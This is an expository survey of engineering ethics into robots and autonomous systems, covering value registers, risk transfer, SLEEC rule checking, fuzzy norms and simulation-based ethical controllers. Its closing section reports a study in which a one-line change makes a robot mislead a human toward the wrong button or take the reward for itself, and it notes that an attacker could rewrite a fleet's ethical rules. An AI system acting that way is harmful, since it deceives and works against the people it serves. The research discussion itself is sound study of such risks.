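The team then turns each value into requirements. For the woman with the care robot, privacy might include knowing when the camera is on, so one requirement could be that she can see this from her chair without opening an app. Next, the team asks how the system could fail to meet this requirement. If software controls the indicator light, a fault could leave the light off while the camera records, so the engineers wire the light to the camera's power supply. The team records these steps in a numbered "value register", so an investigator can later trace the wiring back to the woman's wish. Some requirements apply to the organisation instead of the machine, such as hiring enough shop staff to answer calls for help.

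Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the values by their importance to the organisation, taking account of the law and existing ethical guidelines. They do not have to score the values on a common numerical scale, but the ranking is still a judgement, and a company may care less about dignity than its customers do.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A team cannot remove every risk, so it needs a rule for when to stop trying. British safety practice requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Engineers keep reducing a risk until the cost, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 applies the same rule to ethical risks, although it is hard to judge what is disproportionate when the harm, such as embarrassment, cannot be measured.

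Menon and Alexander point out that many guidance documents require only the overall risk of a system to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and include little about how to balance the individual risks within it. A design can therefore reduce the overall risk while moving some of it from one group of people to another. They call this risk transfer and argue that designers must justify it explicitly even when the overall risk falls. The people who bear more of the risk may not have consented to it, or even know how the system behaves.

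In an invented example, a city introduces a fleet of driverless cars, and yearly road deaths fall from 100 to 70 while cyclists' deaths rise from 10 to 15. Deaths among everyone else therefore fall from 90 to 55, and the cyclists' share of all deaths rises from 10% to about 21%.

The case for accepting the fleet is that 30 fewer people die each year. Withdrawing it would save five cyclists, but 35 other people would die. Many cyclists also travel by car, so their total risk may have fallen. Societies accept some transfers of risk like this, and Menon and Alexander give the example of compulsory vaccination, which reduces overall mortality but harms a few vulnerable people. The comparison is imperfect, because most vaccinated people gain some protection themselves, whereas someone who only cycles may gain nothing from safer cars.

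The objection is that cyclists bear the harm while others get most of the benefit. Cyclists did not agree to this, have no bodywork to protect them, and pose little danger to people in cars. McDermid and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as being between maximising safety across all road users and ensuring that each individual has an equal right to safety. Anyone who takes that equal right seriously can't offset five deaths in one group with 35 lives saved in another.

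Before choosing a side, the designer should check what the figures mean. With counts this small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five between two years. Cycling may also have become more popular. If the total distance cycled has doubled, the risk per kilometre has fallen by a quarter even though more cyclists die.

If the rise is real, the next question is whether the designer could reasonably prevent it. Suppose the cars could leave more room when they overtake, and that this would bring cyclists' deaths back to 10 but add a minute to the average journey. The cyclists' risk is then not as low as reasonably practicable. The 30 lives saved overall are a strong reason to keep the fleet running, but they do not justify leaving the overtaking distance unchanged. The choice is much harder if every measure that protects cyclists would cause more deaths elsewhere. In that case,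 keeping the fleet seems defensible, provided that the operator keeps looking for a better measure and cyclists have a say in the decision.

Menon and Alexander describe several "risk profiles" that make such choices explicit. Under "fairness in improvement", designers try to reduce every risk by a similar amount, a standard this fleet clearly does not meet. Under "fairness in outcome", they aim for similar levels of risk, so they work on the most severe risks first. Under "long-term risk benefit", they accept more danger now for less later. Menon and Alexander would use this last profile only to refine another, and only with an explicit justification.

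They also propose an "ethics case", a structured argument that accompanies the safety case. For this fleet, the designer should record at least:

- deaths and serious injuries for each group, with distances travelled and the uncertainty in the figures
- the alternatives considered, their expected effect on each group and the reasons for rejecting them
- the risk profile chosen and the argument for it
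- who spoke for cyclists, and what they objected to
- who accepted the remaining risk, and what new evidence would reopen the decision

### How assessments go wrong

The simplest way to miss a hazard is to overlook someone the system affects. If nobody thinks of the nurse, a care robot's privacy assessment covers only the woman it looks after and her family. Winfield and Winkle advise design teams not to rely on their own judgement, and to involve potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds. People who will never use the system, such as cyclists who share the road with a driverless car, also need to be involved.

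Hazards that arise from interaction are harder to find, because each part may look harmless on its own. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a safety technique in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "late" and "never" to each function. The team asks what would happen if the robot's behaviour differed in that way from what the user expects. For the tablet reminder, "late" leads quickly to the clock that nobody changed for summer time, and "more" suggests a repeated reminder that prompts the woman to take a second dose.

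Menon and colleagues tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot that offers to set up a video call when it detects that its user may be lonely. They imagined Ari misreading the user's face until the user began to doubt their own feelings. This "erosion of confidence" was one of two hazards they found that BS 8611 does not specifically list. They recorded 21 hazards, although several, including lack of privacy, appear under more than one function. The five participants were the paper's authors, and they did not have time to analyse Ari's medication reminder.

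Mitigations can interact too. Winfield and Winkle want RoboTed's personal data deleted immediately after use, but they also want a data log so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. They reduce this conflict by keeping only the last few hours of the log and storing it on the toy. Identical machines in a fleet can also interact. Menon and Alexander warn of traffic jams when every car follows the same route because none would gain by changing. Assessing a single car would not reveal this problem.

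An assessment can also come too late. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose when the values work began, and its managers were then less willing to change course. McDermid and colleagues recommend arguing about trade-offs while the team is still comparing concepts, when a camera can be removed by changing a drawing.

### Whether the products improve

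The best comparative evidence is about the ideas people produce when planning a product. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared ordinary product roadmapping, which plans features around markets and technology, with the three moral questions. Participants planned a food-delivery app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system. The questions produced more than three times as many ideas about values, and the ideas were more varied and original. Some of the increase may reflect the number of prompts, since a person who answers three questions about values will probably mention more values.

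There is less evidence about design decisions. After a trial on UNICEF's Yoma platform, its chief technology officer estimated that the approach brought an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and said he would use it again. This is a single estimate, reported by Spiekermann and Winkler, and Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that developed IEEE 7000. It also describes a change in how people design, which may not benefit users. The RoboTed assessment led to the removal of a risky function, but the toy was imaginary.

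None of these studies compared finished products built with and without an ethical assessment. Such a study would need a way to tell which product behaved better, and *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes measuring a system's ethicality as an open challenge. A trial could begin with things that are easier to count, such as how many users know when the camera is on and how many permanently switch the robot off.

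## Turning principles into rules a machine can follow

One mitigation for the care robot was to give a silent tablet reminder when its owner has company. A nurse could follow that instruction at once, but software needs more detail. Engineers have to specify which event starts the reminder, how the robot detects company, how soon it must act and what it does if the owner misses the reminder.

Rules for people rarely contain the detail a machine needs. The UK Highway Code tells drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can after overtaking, but not to "cut in". Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, point out that learner drivers spend much of their training on the special cases that such rules leave open. Someone has to write these cases down for a driverless car.

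Townsend, Paterson and Arvind (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, developed a way to do this with SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A SLEEC rule tells a machine how to respond in a particular situation but does not set its overall goals, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains. Calinescu and colleagues organise the work into five stages:

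1. Specify what the machine can sense and do.
2. Elicit rules from the people with a stake in it.
3. Check the rules for conflicts and other defects.
4. Build the rules into the machine.
5. Verify that the machine follows them.

The team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem, such as a rule that depends on something the machine cannot yet detect.

### From a principle to a rule

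Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the process with ALMI, a prototype home-care robot with a wheeled base and an arm. Its intended user has mild cognitive and physical impairments. Together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, the developers chose two tasks for the robot: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire.

In the first stage, the team lists the robot's capabilities as events and measures. An event happens at a moment, such as `HumanOnFloor`, `SmokeDetectorAlarm` or `CallEmergencySupport`. A measure is a value the robot can read when needed, such as `humanAssents`, which records whether the user agrees to a call for help. Some capabilities create ethical problems, such as a camera's effect on privacy, while others are needed to solve them. The team added `humanAssents` only after considering ethical frameworks.

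In the second stage, the team starts from principles such as respect for autonomy. No sensor measures autonomy, so the team chooses a proxy, something the robot can observe that stands for the principle. Here the proxy is assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition. The team then uses the proxy to write a rule that if the user has fallen and does not assent, the robot must not call for help for a set time.

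A robot can follow a rule based on assent perfectly and still fail to respect a person's autonomy. A woman who has hit her head may refuse help because she is confused, and another may have told her doctor months ago that she never wants an ambulance. The robot may also mishear the answer. Assent is still a reasonable proxy, because asking a person is better than ignoring her.

### The grammar of a rule

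A SLEEC rule has this form, with optional parts in brackets:

```
when trigger [and condition]
then response [within time]
unless exception [then other response]
```

The exception is called a defeater, because it cancels or replaces the normal response. A rule can have several defeaters, and if more than one applies, the outermost one determines the response. An "otherwise" clause gives a fallback if the robot misses the first response. The silent reminder might be written as "when `TabletTime` then `RemindAloud` within 5 minutes unless `hasCompany` then `RemindSilently`".

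Rules that contain the word "unless" are easy to misread. Suppose a robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. Most people would conclude that it must keep them closed if she is undressed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that the sentence only suggests this. Logically, it requires the robot to open the curtains on request if she is dressed, but sets no requirement if she is undressed. A rule writer who wants to forbid opening them in that case has to add the ban explicitly after the "unless" clause.

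With an alternative response, "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" becomes two ordinary conditionals:

(not ψ → φ) and (ψ → χ)

The full curtain rule, from Townsend and colleagues, has a second defeater. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard and colleagues translate the rule into three cases: dressed, undressed but not highly distressed, and undressed and highly distressed. The robot keeps the curtains closed only in the second case. The order of the defeaters determines which consideration overrides which.

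Natural language also causes smaller problems, such as words with more than one meaning. In the original curtain rule, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains, and the robot "tells" her why it won't. The first "tells" means "asks" and the second means "says", so whoever formalises the rule has to separate them.

### A fall and a fire

Three of ALMI's rules matter here. The last is a revised version of R3.

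| Rule | Trigger | Normal response | Exception | Response in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Smoke alarm | Call for help within 2 minutes | None | |
| R3 | User on the floor | Call for help within 4 minutes | She does not assent | Do not call for 4 minutes |
| R3′ | User on the floor | Call for help within 4 minutes | She does not assent and is responsive | Do not call for 1 minute |

R2 and R3 both look sensible, but they can conflict. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, which bans the call until minute *B*. The smoke alarm sounds at minute *a*, so the robot must call between minute *a* and minute *a* + 2. It has no permitted moment to call if that whole period lies within the ban, which happens when

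*a* + 2 ≤ *B*

With *B* = 4, every alarm in the first two minutes after the fall causes a conflict. An alarm at minute 3 does not, because the robot can call just after minute 4 and still meet its deadline at minute 5.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by reducing the ban to one minute. The inequality then holds only if *a* is −1 or less, so no alarm after the fall causes a conflict. Their text gives the original ban as three minutes, but their table gives four. They also report a conflict for an alarm within three minutes of the fall, which is too broad for either figure. A three-minute ban conflicts only with alarms in the first minute.

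A negative *a* means the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose it sounds 90 seconds before, and the robot has not called by the time she falls. The robot then has 30 seconds left to call, all of them inside the new one-minute ban. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this, but R2 lets it wait two minutes. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, would count this as a conflict, because the robot has broken no rule up to the fall but can't avoid breaking one afterwards. The repair therefore works only if the alarm sounds after the fall or the robot calls promptly.

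R3 has a second, more alarming defect. An unconscious woman cannot assent, so R3 forbids the robot to call for her. The ban ends after four minutes, but even then the rule permits a call without requiring one. R3′ corrects this by applying the ban only when the user is responsive. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

The formal rule also has to match the order in which things happen. In the logic that Feng and colleagues use, a rule's conditions have the values they held when the rule was triggered. If the robot reports `HumanOnFloor` as soon as it sees the fall, it has not yet asked her anything, so `humanAssents` holds an old answer or a default. One solution is to report the event only after she has had a few seconds to reply.

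### Checking a set of rules

The conflict between R2 and R3 is easy to find by hand, but real rule sets contain dozens of rules. Engineers can check them in two complementary ways.

The first uses process algebra, a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it can perform. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) translates each rule into a version of this notation with an event called "tock", which marks one unit of time passing. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a model, then compares the rules in pairs. It reports conflicts, where no robot could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. The paper demonstrates the method on a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress.

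The second method examines the whole set together. Feng and colleagues translate the rules into logic and use a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a situation in which a set of statements is true. Here the situation is a timeline of events and measured values. Different searches reveal four kinds of defect:

| Defect | What the checker looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation in which the robot can't avoid breaking a rule | The smoke alarm sounds one minute after the user falls and refuses help |
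| Redundancy | No timeline breaks this rule while obeying all the others | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but two others already make it do so within 20 |
| Insufficiency | A timeline that obeys every rule and still includes something undesirable | The robot opens the curtains on an undressed user because "unless" cancelled a duty without adding a ban |
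| Over-restrictiveness | No timeline obeys every rule and includes something the robot is meant to do | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but the rules make it leave within 25 |

The last example shows why comparing rules in pairs is not enough. One rule gives the robot 10 minutes to call support after a fall, and another makes it leave within 15 minutes of that call. Neither rule alone prevents a 30-minute stay, but together they do. The redundancy also involves three rules, so comparing pairs would miss it.

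To check rules for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, people must also write down what the robot must never do and what it must remain able to do. The checker found the problem with the unconscious woman because helping her was part of the robot's stated purpose. If nobody had thought of her, the same rules would have passed, so these checks depend on the earlier search for hazards.

Feng and colleagues look for cases where one duty directly blocks another, but they leave out some less direct conflicts. Every conflict they report is real, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

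### What the tools found

Feng and colleagues tested their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on nine case studies, including ALMI, a forest-protection system, a hospital triage system and a driver-attention monitor. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules between them and reviewed them by hand before the tool checked them.

The tool still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency, taking less than a minute per case study on a laptop. Another six reported insufficiencies were spurious because the description of the undesirable behaviour was too general. The four main figures total 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports only 40 issues for a study that also produced 233 rules. The total is therefore uncertain, but the rules clearly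 still contained defects after careful people had discussed and agreed on them.

The conflicts were also of a kind people tend to miss. Each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures. The driver monitor alone had eight.

More than half of the defects were insufficiencies. Of the changes made to repair the rule sets, 60% added a rule, 23% refined rules, 10% deleted them and 7% merged them. Rule sets therefore tend to grow during repair, and the team has to rerun the checks because each new rule may introduce a conflict.

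The evaluation's main weakness is that the people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from the tool's developers. It also had no control group. The participants thought that using the tool instead of the manual review would have saved at least 10 hours, which is plausible but only their estimate.

Kolyakov and colleagues later compared two versions of the tool with four practitioners: a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. The new version hides measures that are irrelevant to a conflict and helps users complete the rules as they type. All four worked faster with it. On average, they took about 43% less time to understand and resolve a conflict, and about 52% less for an insufficiency. Each person used the two versions on different case studies, so case difficulty may explain part of the improvement. More importantly,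 the experiment did not assess whether the repairs were good.

### Who settles a conflict

The repair to R3 shows why speed is not enough. Reducing the ban from four minutes to one removes most of the clash with the smoke alarm, but it also changes what happens when there is no fire. Under R3, a woman who has slipped, feels fine and refuses help can be sure that the robot won't call anyone for four minutes. Under R3′ it may call after one, so a change made to fix a problem with smoke alarms gives her refusal less weight.

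R3′ doesn't handle the fire well either. If the alarm sounds just after she falls and refuses help, the rules make the robot wait out the minute before it calls. The timing is consistent, but few people would want a robot to wait during a fire.

Changing R2 could also remove the conflict. Kolyakov and colleagues allow 300 seconds for the emergency call after a smoke alarm. With a four-minute ban, this deadline would always leave the robot some time when it is allowed to call, if the alarm came after the fall. It would also allow a slower response to every fire. A consistency check can't distinguish this repair from a better one, because both remove the conflict.

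A better repair would make the smoke alarm an exception to the ban. Her refusal would still apply in full after an ordinary fall, but the robot could call at once in a fire. Calinescu and colleagues come close to this in the fourth stage, where the smoke rule takes priority over R3′ in the running robot. With that priority, fires are no longer a reason to shorten the ban.

They implement the rules partly through training data and partly through guardrails, which are software checks that can block an action while the robot is running. They describe the guardrail for R3′ as letting the robot call after a fall only if the user assents, except when the smoke alarm sounds. This omits the condition that her assent is required only if she is responsive. An engineer who followed the description literally would bring back the ban on helping an unconscious woman. The fifth stage, which checks the robot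 against its rules, should catch such a mistake.

The tools don't determine who should choose between repairs. In the evaluation by Feng and colleagues, the people who wrote the rules also repaired them. They asked for the tool to suggest repairs, which the developers plan to add. Suggestions would save time, but a program that looks for the smallest change to the rules might well propose replacing a 4 with a 1. It would be safer to show several repairs and describe what each would mean for the user.

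Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, argue that choosing one value over another, such as safety over autonomy, requires value judgement and compromise, and they propose doing this through interaction between people and machines. This suits many everyday conflicts. For example, a robot can ask the user before interrupting a phone call with a meal reminder. Interaction works badly in an emergency, when the user may be frightened or unconscious.

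Emergency conflicts are best settled in advance, by different people depending on the conflict. When the robot arrives, the user could choose how long it should respect her refusal of help after an ordinary fall, since that is mostly her own business. Someone she trusts could help if she has trouble deciding. A fire also endangers her neighbours, so her refusal shouldn't delay the emergency call. Some disagreements will remain. In one case study, a tool found a timeline in which patients disconnected their own health sensors, but it couldn't determine whether to forbid this. The participants had to discuss whether letting patients do so was bad behaviour at all.

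### Conditions that come in degrees

Even a consistent rule can contain a condition that the robot can't easily evaluate, such as "highly distressed" in the curtain rule. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) says more generally that behaviour people find obviously reasonable is very hard to write down as requirements.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) addresses such conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The method first replaces "unless" with a chain of explicit tests. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. If she is undressed but not highly distressed, it keeps them closed. Otherwise, it opens them.

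To decide whether the user is dressed, the robot adds up scores that she has given to types of clothing. In the proposal's example, a top scores 0.4, a skirt or trousers 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8, and the threshold is 0.8. A top and skirt are therefore enough, and so is a nightgown. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, because people differ about what counts as dressed and each user can set her own scores.

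Distress takes more work. The robot uses her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and estimates how well each fits one of three levels. A heart rate can be partly medium and partly high, for example. Every combination of levels has a distress score *D*ᵢ, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. Its weight *w*ᵢ is the worst of the four fits, so a combination counts only as much as its least convincing part. The final score is the weighted average:

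*D*\* = Σ *D*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

If she is undressed and *D*\* is above 0.6, the robot opens the curtains.

Defining one phrase in one rule this way requires many choices. Four measurements with three levels each give 81 combinations, and someone has to assign a distress score to each. (Assadi and Inverardi give a maximum of 243 rules because they also count the three possible answers for each combination.) Someone also has to set the boundaries between levels and the final threshold.

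The choices are also hard to justify. For a 40-year-old, the main heart-rate boundaries are 90, 153 and 180 beats per minute. These are 50%, 85% and 100% of the usual estimate of maximum heart rate at that age, so they look like a scale for exercise. A terrified woman sitting in bed with a heart rate of 120 would count as medium. Fever and exertion can also change these measurements in someone who is not distressed.

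In the single worked case, the score is 0.635 and the robot opens the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi interpret this score as high distress, but by their formula, if only medium and high combinations contribute, the medium ones have 55% of the weight. The robot exposes an undressed woman to the street because the score exceeds the threshold of 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 would have kept the curtains closed. They did not test the method with users.

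The paper presents the method as a way to overcome ethical dilemmas by balancing privacy against the user's wishes and health. Most of that balancing happened earlier, when the curtain rule was written to let high distress outweigh privacy. Fuzzy logic helps the robot judge whether the user is distressed enough for that exception to apply. This is useful if the scores match the judgement of people around her, which a trial could test by comparing them with nurses' assessments. For the curtains, a simpler design might have the robot offer her a dressing gown first.

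## Choosing actions by simulating their consequences

A factory's rules may cover one fire but not two at once. A system can fill such gaps by comparing the predicted outcomes of its possible actions. Researchers have tried this in simulated fires on a train and in a factory, and on small robots in a laboratory.

### A controller with three strategies

Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose a controller that first classifies the situation, meaning the latest event together with the current state of the system. It then uses one of three strategies:

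1. In a normal situation with no ethical risk, the system works as usual behind a safety filter, which might cap a speed command.
2. In a recognised situation with an ethical risk, the controller applies its rules. If they leave several options, or none, it simulates what it could do and compares the results.
3. In a situation it can't classify, the controller simulates a short list of default behaviours and uses the best one.

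The simulations run on a digital twin, a model of the system and its surroundings that uses live sensor data. Before the controller acts on a simulation, it logs the decision and the data behind it. Investigators can use the log after an accident, and designers can use it to add the new situation to those that every machine in the fleet recognises, so the third strategy becomes rarer over time. Trentesaux and Karnouskos describe logging only for decisions that involve a simulation, but an investigator would want a record of the others too.

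The design depends heavily on the classifier, which has to detect that a situation is new. Two fires look a lot like one, so the classifier could label them "fire". The system would then apply the ordinary rule, and there might be no sign in the log that anything unusual had happened. In their factory example, Trentesaux and Karnouskos assume that the classifier recognises the situation as new.

### Fire on a train and in a factory

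In the first case study, an autonomous train detects a fire while carrying 90 passengers through a tunnel. Its rules allow three stopping places. If it stops at once, the doors open and the passengers try to reach safe places in the tunnel. If it drives on, the doors stay shut and the fire spreads until the train stops.

The second case study is a factory with 37 workers. Its designers planned for one fire but not two. The controller can sound the alarm and either open all the doors or direct everyone to one exit.

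| Case | Option | Saved | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Stop at once | 63 | 27 |
| Train | Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| Train | Stop 300 m beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |
| Factory | Open all doors | 28 | 9 |
| Factory | Direct everyone to the west exit | 32 | 5 |
| Factory | Direct everyone to the east exit | 12 | 25 |
| Factory | Direct everyone to the north exit | 21 | 16 |

The controller stops the train at the end of the tunnel and sends the workers west. Trentesaux and Karnouskos conclude that leaving out such a mechanism may worsen the results. They compare 84 survivors with 63 in the train case, and 32 with 28 in the factory case.

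The comparison with 63 makes the simulation look more useful than it is. Trentesaux and Karnouskos write that a human conductor already looks for the best place to stop, and a fixed rule to leave the tunnel first would have saved 83 or 84 passengers without any simulation. Simulation would be more valuable where that rule might fail, such as when the exit is many kilometres away and the fire is spreading quickly, but the case study doesn't include such a situation.

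The figures also don't justify stopping at the end of the tunnel rather than 300 m beyond it. The difference is one passenger, and Trentesaux and Karnouskos report a single figure for each option, with no range. If each passenger independently had a 93% chance of surviving, the number of survivors would typically vary by two or three between runs, and the order of the two stops would often reverse. It would be better to treat the stops as equal and choose on other grounds, such as how easily firefighters can reach the train.

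The gap of 21 between stopping at once and stopping at the end of the tunnel is too large for that kind of chance to explain, but it depends on the model. In the digital twin, a person dies above a certain temperature and is unharmed below it. Smoke therefore kills nobody, although choking is one of the dangers Trentesaux and Karnouskos give for stopping in the tunnel. Including smoke might make stopping at once look even worse, but smoke might also kill passengers shut in the carriages while the train drives on. The models of fire and human behaviour are also very simple. Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn against taking the results literally, since they mainly wanted to illustrate the controller.

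In the factory, the simulation assumes that every worker obeys. Real workers might not hear the advice, or might refuse to walk past a nearby door. Bad advice would also do more harm than good advice does good. Sending everyone west saves four more people than opening all the doors, but sending everyone east saves 16 fewer. If a faulty sensor made the controller choose east instead of west in a share *q* of such fires, the average number of extra lives saved per fire would be

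4(1 − *q*) − 16*q* = 4 − 20*q*

Advice would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if *q* were above 20%. That leaves a fair margin for error, but it is hard to keep sensors working in a burning building.

Even correct advice could shift risk from some people to others. A worker beside the east door might escape if all the doors opened, but die on the way to the west exit. Directing everyone west would then lead to her death, even though it saves more people overall.

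Both simulations start from people's positions, so here too, saving people requires tracking them. Trentesaux and Karnouskos think detailed tracking may be acceptable in critical industrial sites but less so across a city, and they call for methods that protect privacy. A system could store positions without names, overwrite them every few seconds and release them only when a fire alarm sounds. However, a worker who uses a wheelchair may need a different route, so an accurate simulation would also require some personal information.

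### The consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a similar idea on physical robots. Their "consequence engine" simulates each action a robot could take next and scores the outcomes for the robot and anyone nearby. Robohub describes it as a governor that inhibits bad actions and leaves the robot's own controller in charge.

In the introductory example, a robot and a person are both near a hole. The scores run from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, and a low-speed collision scores 4.

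| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, deliberately bumping into her. An ordinary collision filter would prevent this.

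For the trials, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. H could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, so A could rescue it by getting in its way. A repeated this loop every half second:

1. An overhead tracking system measures where A and H are and which way they are heading.
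2. The engine simulates about 30 possible moves for A, each for 10 seconds ahead, on the assumption that H will carry straight on.
3. It scores each move by how close it brings A to its goal and penalises moves into the hole. If H is in danger, moves towards H get a large bonus.
4. A begins the move with the best score.

H never drove perfectly straight, but A started each prediction from fresh positions, and the error shrank as it came closer.

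When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its route, deflected H and then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues do not state how many runs each trial included, so these results are hard to assess.

A also relied on a laptop to run the engine and its simulator, and on the tracking system for most of its sensing. The map was fixed in advance, so A couldn't respond to changes in the arena. The rescue worked because H automatically turned away from obstacles, but a person might step around the robot and still fall into the hole.

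### Two robots in danger

In a third trial, Winfield and colleagues added a second stand-in for a human, H2. H and H2 started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in 19 (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it rescued both. It rescued neither in the other 14. In the failed run they describe in detail, A tried to reach both at once and got to neither in time. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls this "dithering".

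The successes came from small differences in where and when the robots started. If the engine detected danger to one robot first, A went to that one and sometimes had time to reach the other as well.

The engine keeps no memory from one cycle to the next. This helps A correct its predictions, but it also means A is not committed to a rescue it has already begun, which probably makes dithering more likely. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

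That is a good reason not to let engineers rank people by age, for example. However, A could pick one person at random and stick to that choice without ranking anyone. Someone about to fall into a hole would surely prefer an even chance of rescue to a robot that hesitates until it is too late to save either person.

### Later trials with humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 cm tall. One again stood in for the human. The other had an "ethical layer", which simulated its options about once a second and calculated the human's safety from *d*, the predicted final distance in metres from a dangerous place:

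safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the human's safety is above 0.75 (more than about 36 cm away), the robot considers its orders and its own safety. Otherwise, the score depends only on the human's safety.

Vanderelst and Winfield show five runs for each of four experiments. The robot avoided the dangerous place when it had no orders, but went there when the human told it to. It also approached the dangerous place to stop the human from getting there, even when it had orders to go elsewhere.

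The ethical layer imposed an action only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This prevented the robot from switching between actions because of tiny differences. But if two rescues were equally urgent, neither would lead by 0.2, so the layer would impose neither. The experiments included only one human.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, point out that an ethical layer can't rescue anyone if it only vetoes actions the controller proposes. The 2014 engine avoided this problem by treating points on a small grid as possible moves, which would require far too many simulations in most real settings. Their robot creates three possible interception points, but only when all of the controller's suggestions leave the human in danger. It compares options by rules in order of priority instead of a single score,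 much like software agents that rank plans, which makes the choice easier to verify formally. It also keeps a time-stamped log of each comparison, so an investigator can trace why it chose each action.

Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial for each of five experiments with NAO robots. In one rescue, the robot approached the human from the side instead of waiting in the human's path, because the predicted walking times were wrong. It still stopped the human because it kept updating its plan. In another trial, an added rule favoured interception points where the robot would have longer to wait. The robot then met the human on the human's path, but closer to the danger. Bremner and colleagues had also reduced the distance that counted as dangerous, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the new rule.

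In these rescues, the robot walked at only about 4 cm per second and the stand-in human at 2 cm per second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would easily outpace the robot, and would cover 70 times as much ground as the stand-in between two of the robot's decisions.

### Turning the same design to harm

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with a game between two NAO robots. One stood in for a human and chose between two buttons, only one of which earned a reward. The other had information about which button was correct and could do nothing, point to either button or walk to either one.

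The ethical version of the robot chose the action with the best predicted outcome for the human. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code to make two other versions.

| Version | What it maximises | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Takes the correct button and blocks the human | Takes the correct button |
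| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The scores use the same formula as in the 2017 experiments, with *d* now the distance from the wrong button. When the human is heading for the wrong button, the human's score is about 0.08 if the robot does nothing and close to 1 if it points to the correct button, so the ethical version points. The aggressive version uses the same predictions but puts a minus sign in front of the score. Because −0.08 is higher than −1, it does nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each combination in the table, which is enough to demonstrate such a direct effect.

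Vanderelst and Winfield became more pessimistic over time. Their 2016 preprint of the study, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, still advocated ethical robots, alongside governance and laws against misuse. The 2018 version expresses "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A dishonest manufacturer might program a robot to exploit its users, or a user might choose harmful settings. The most serious risk they describe is that a hacker could change the ethical rules of a whole fleet. Encryption would help, but a determined attacker might steal the keys.

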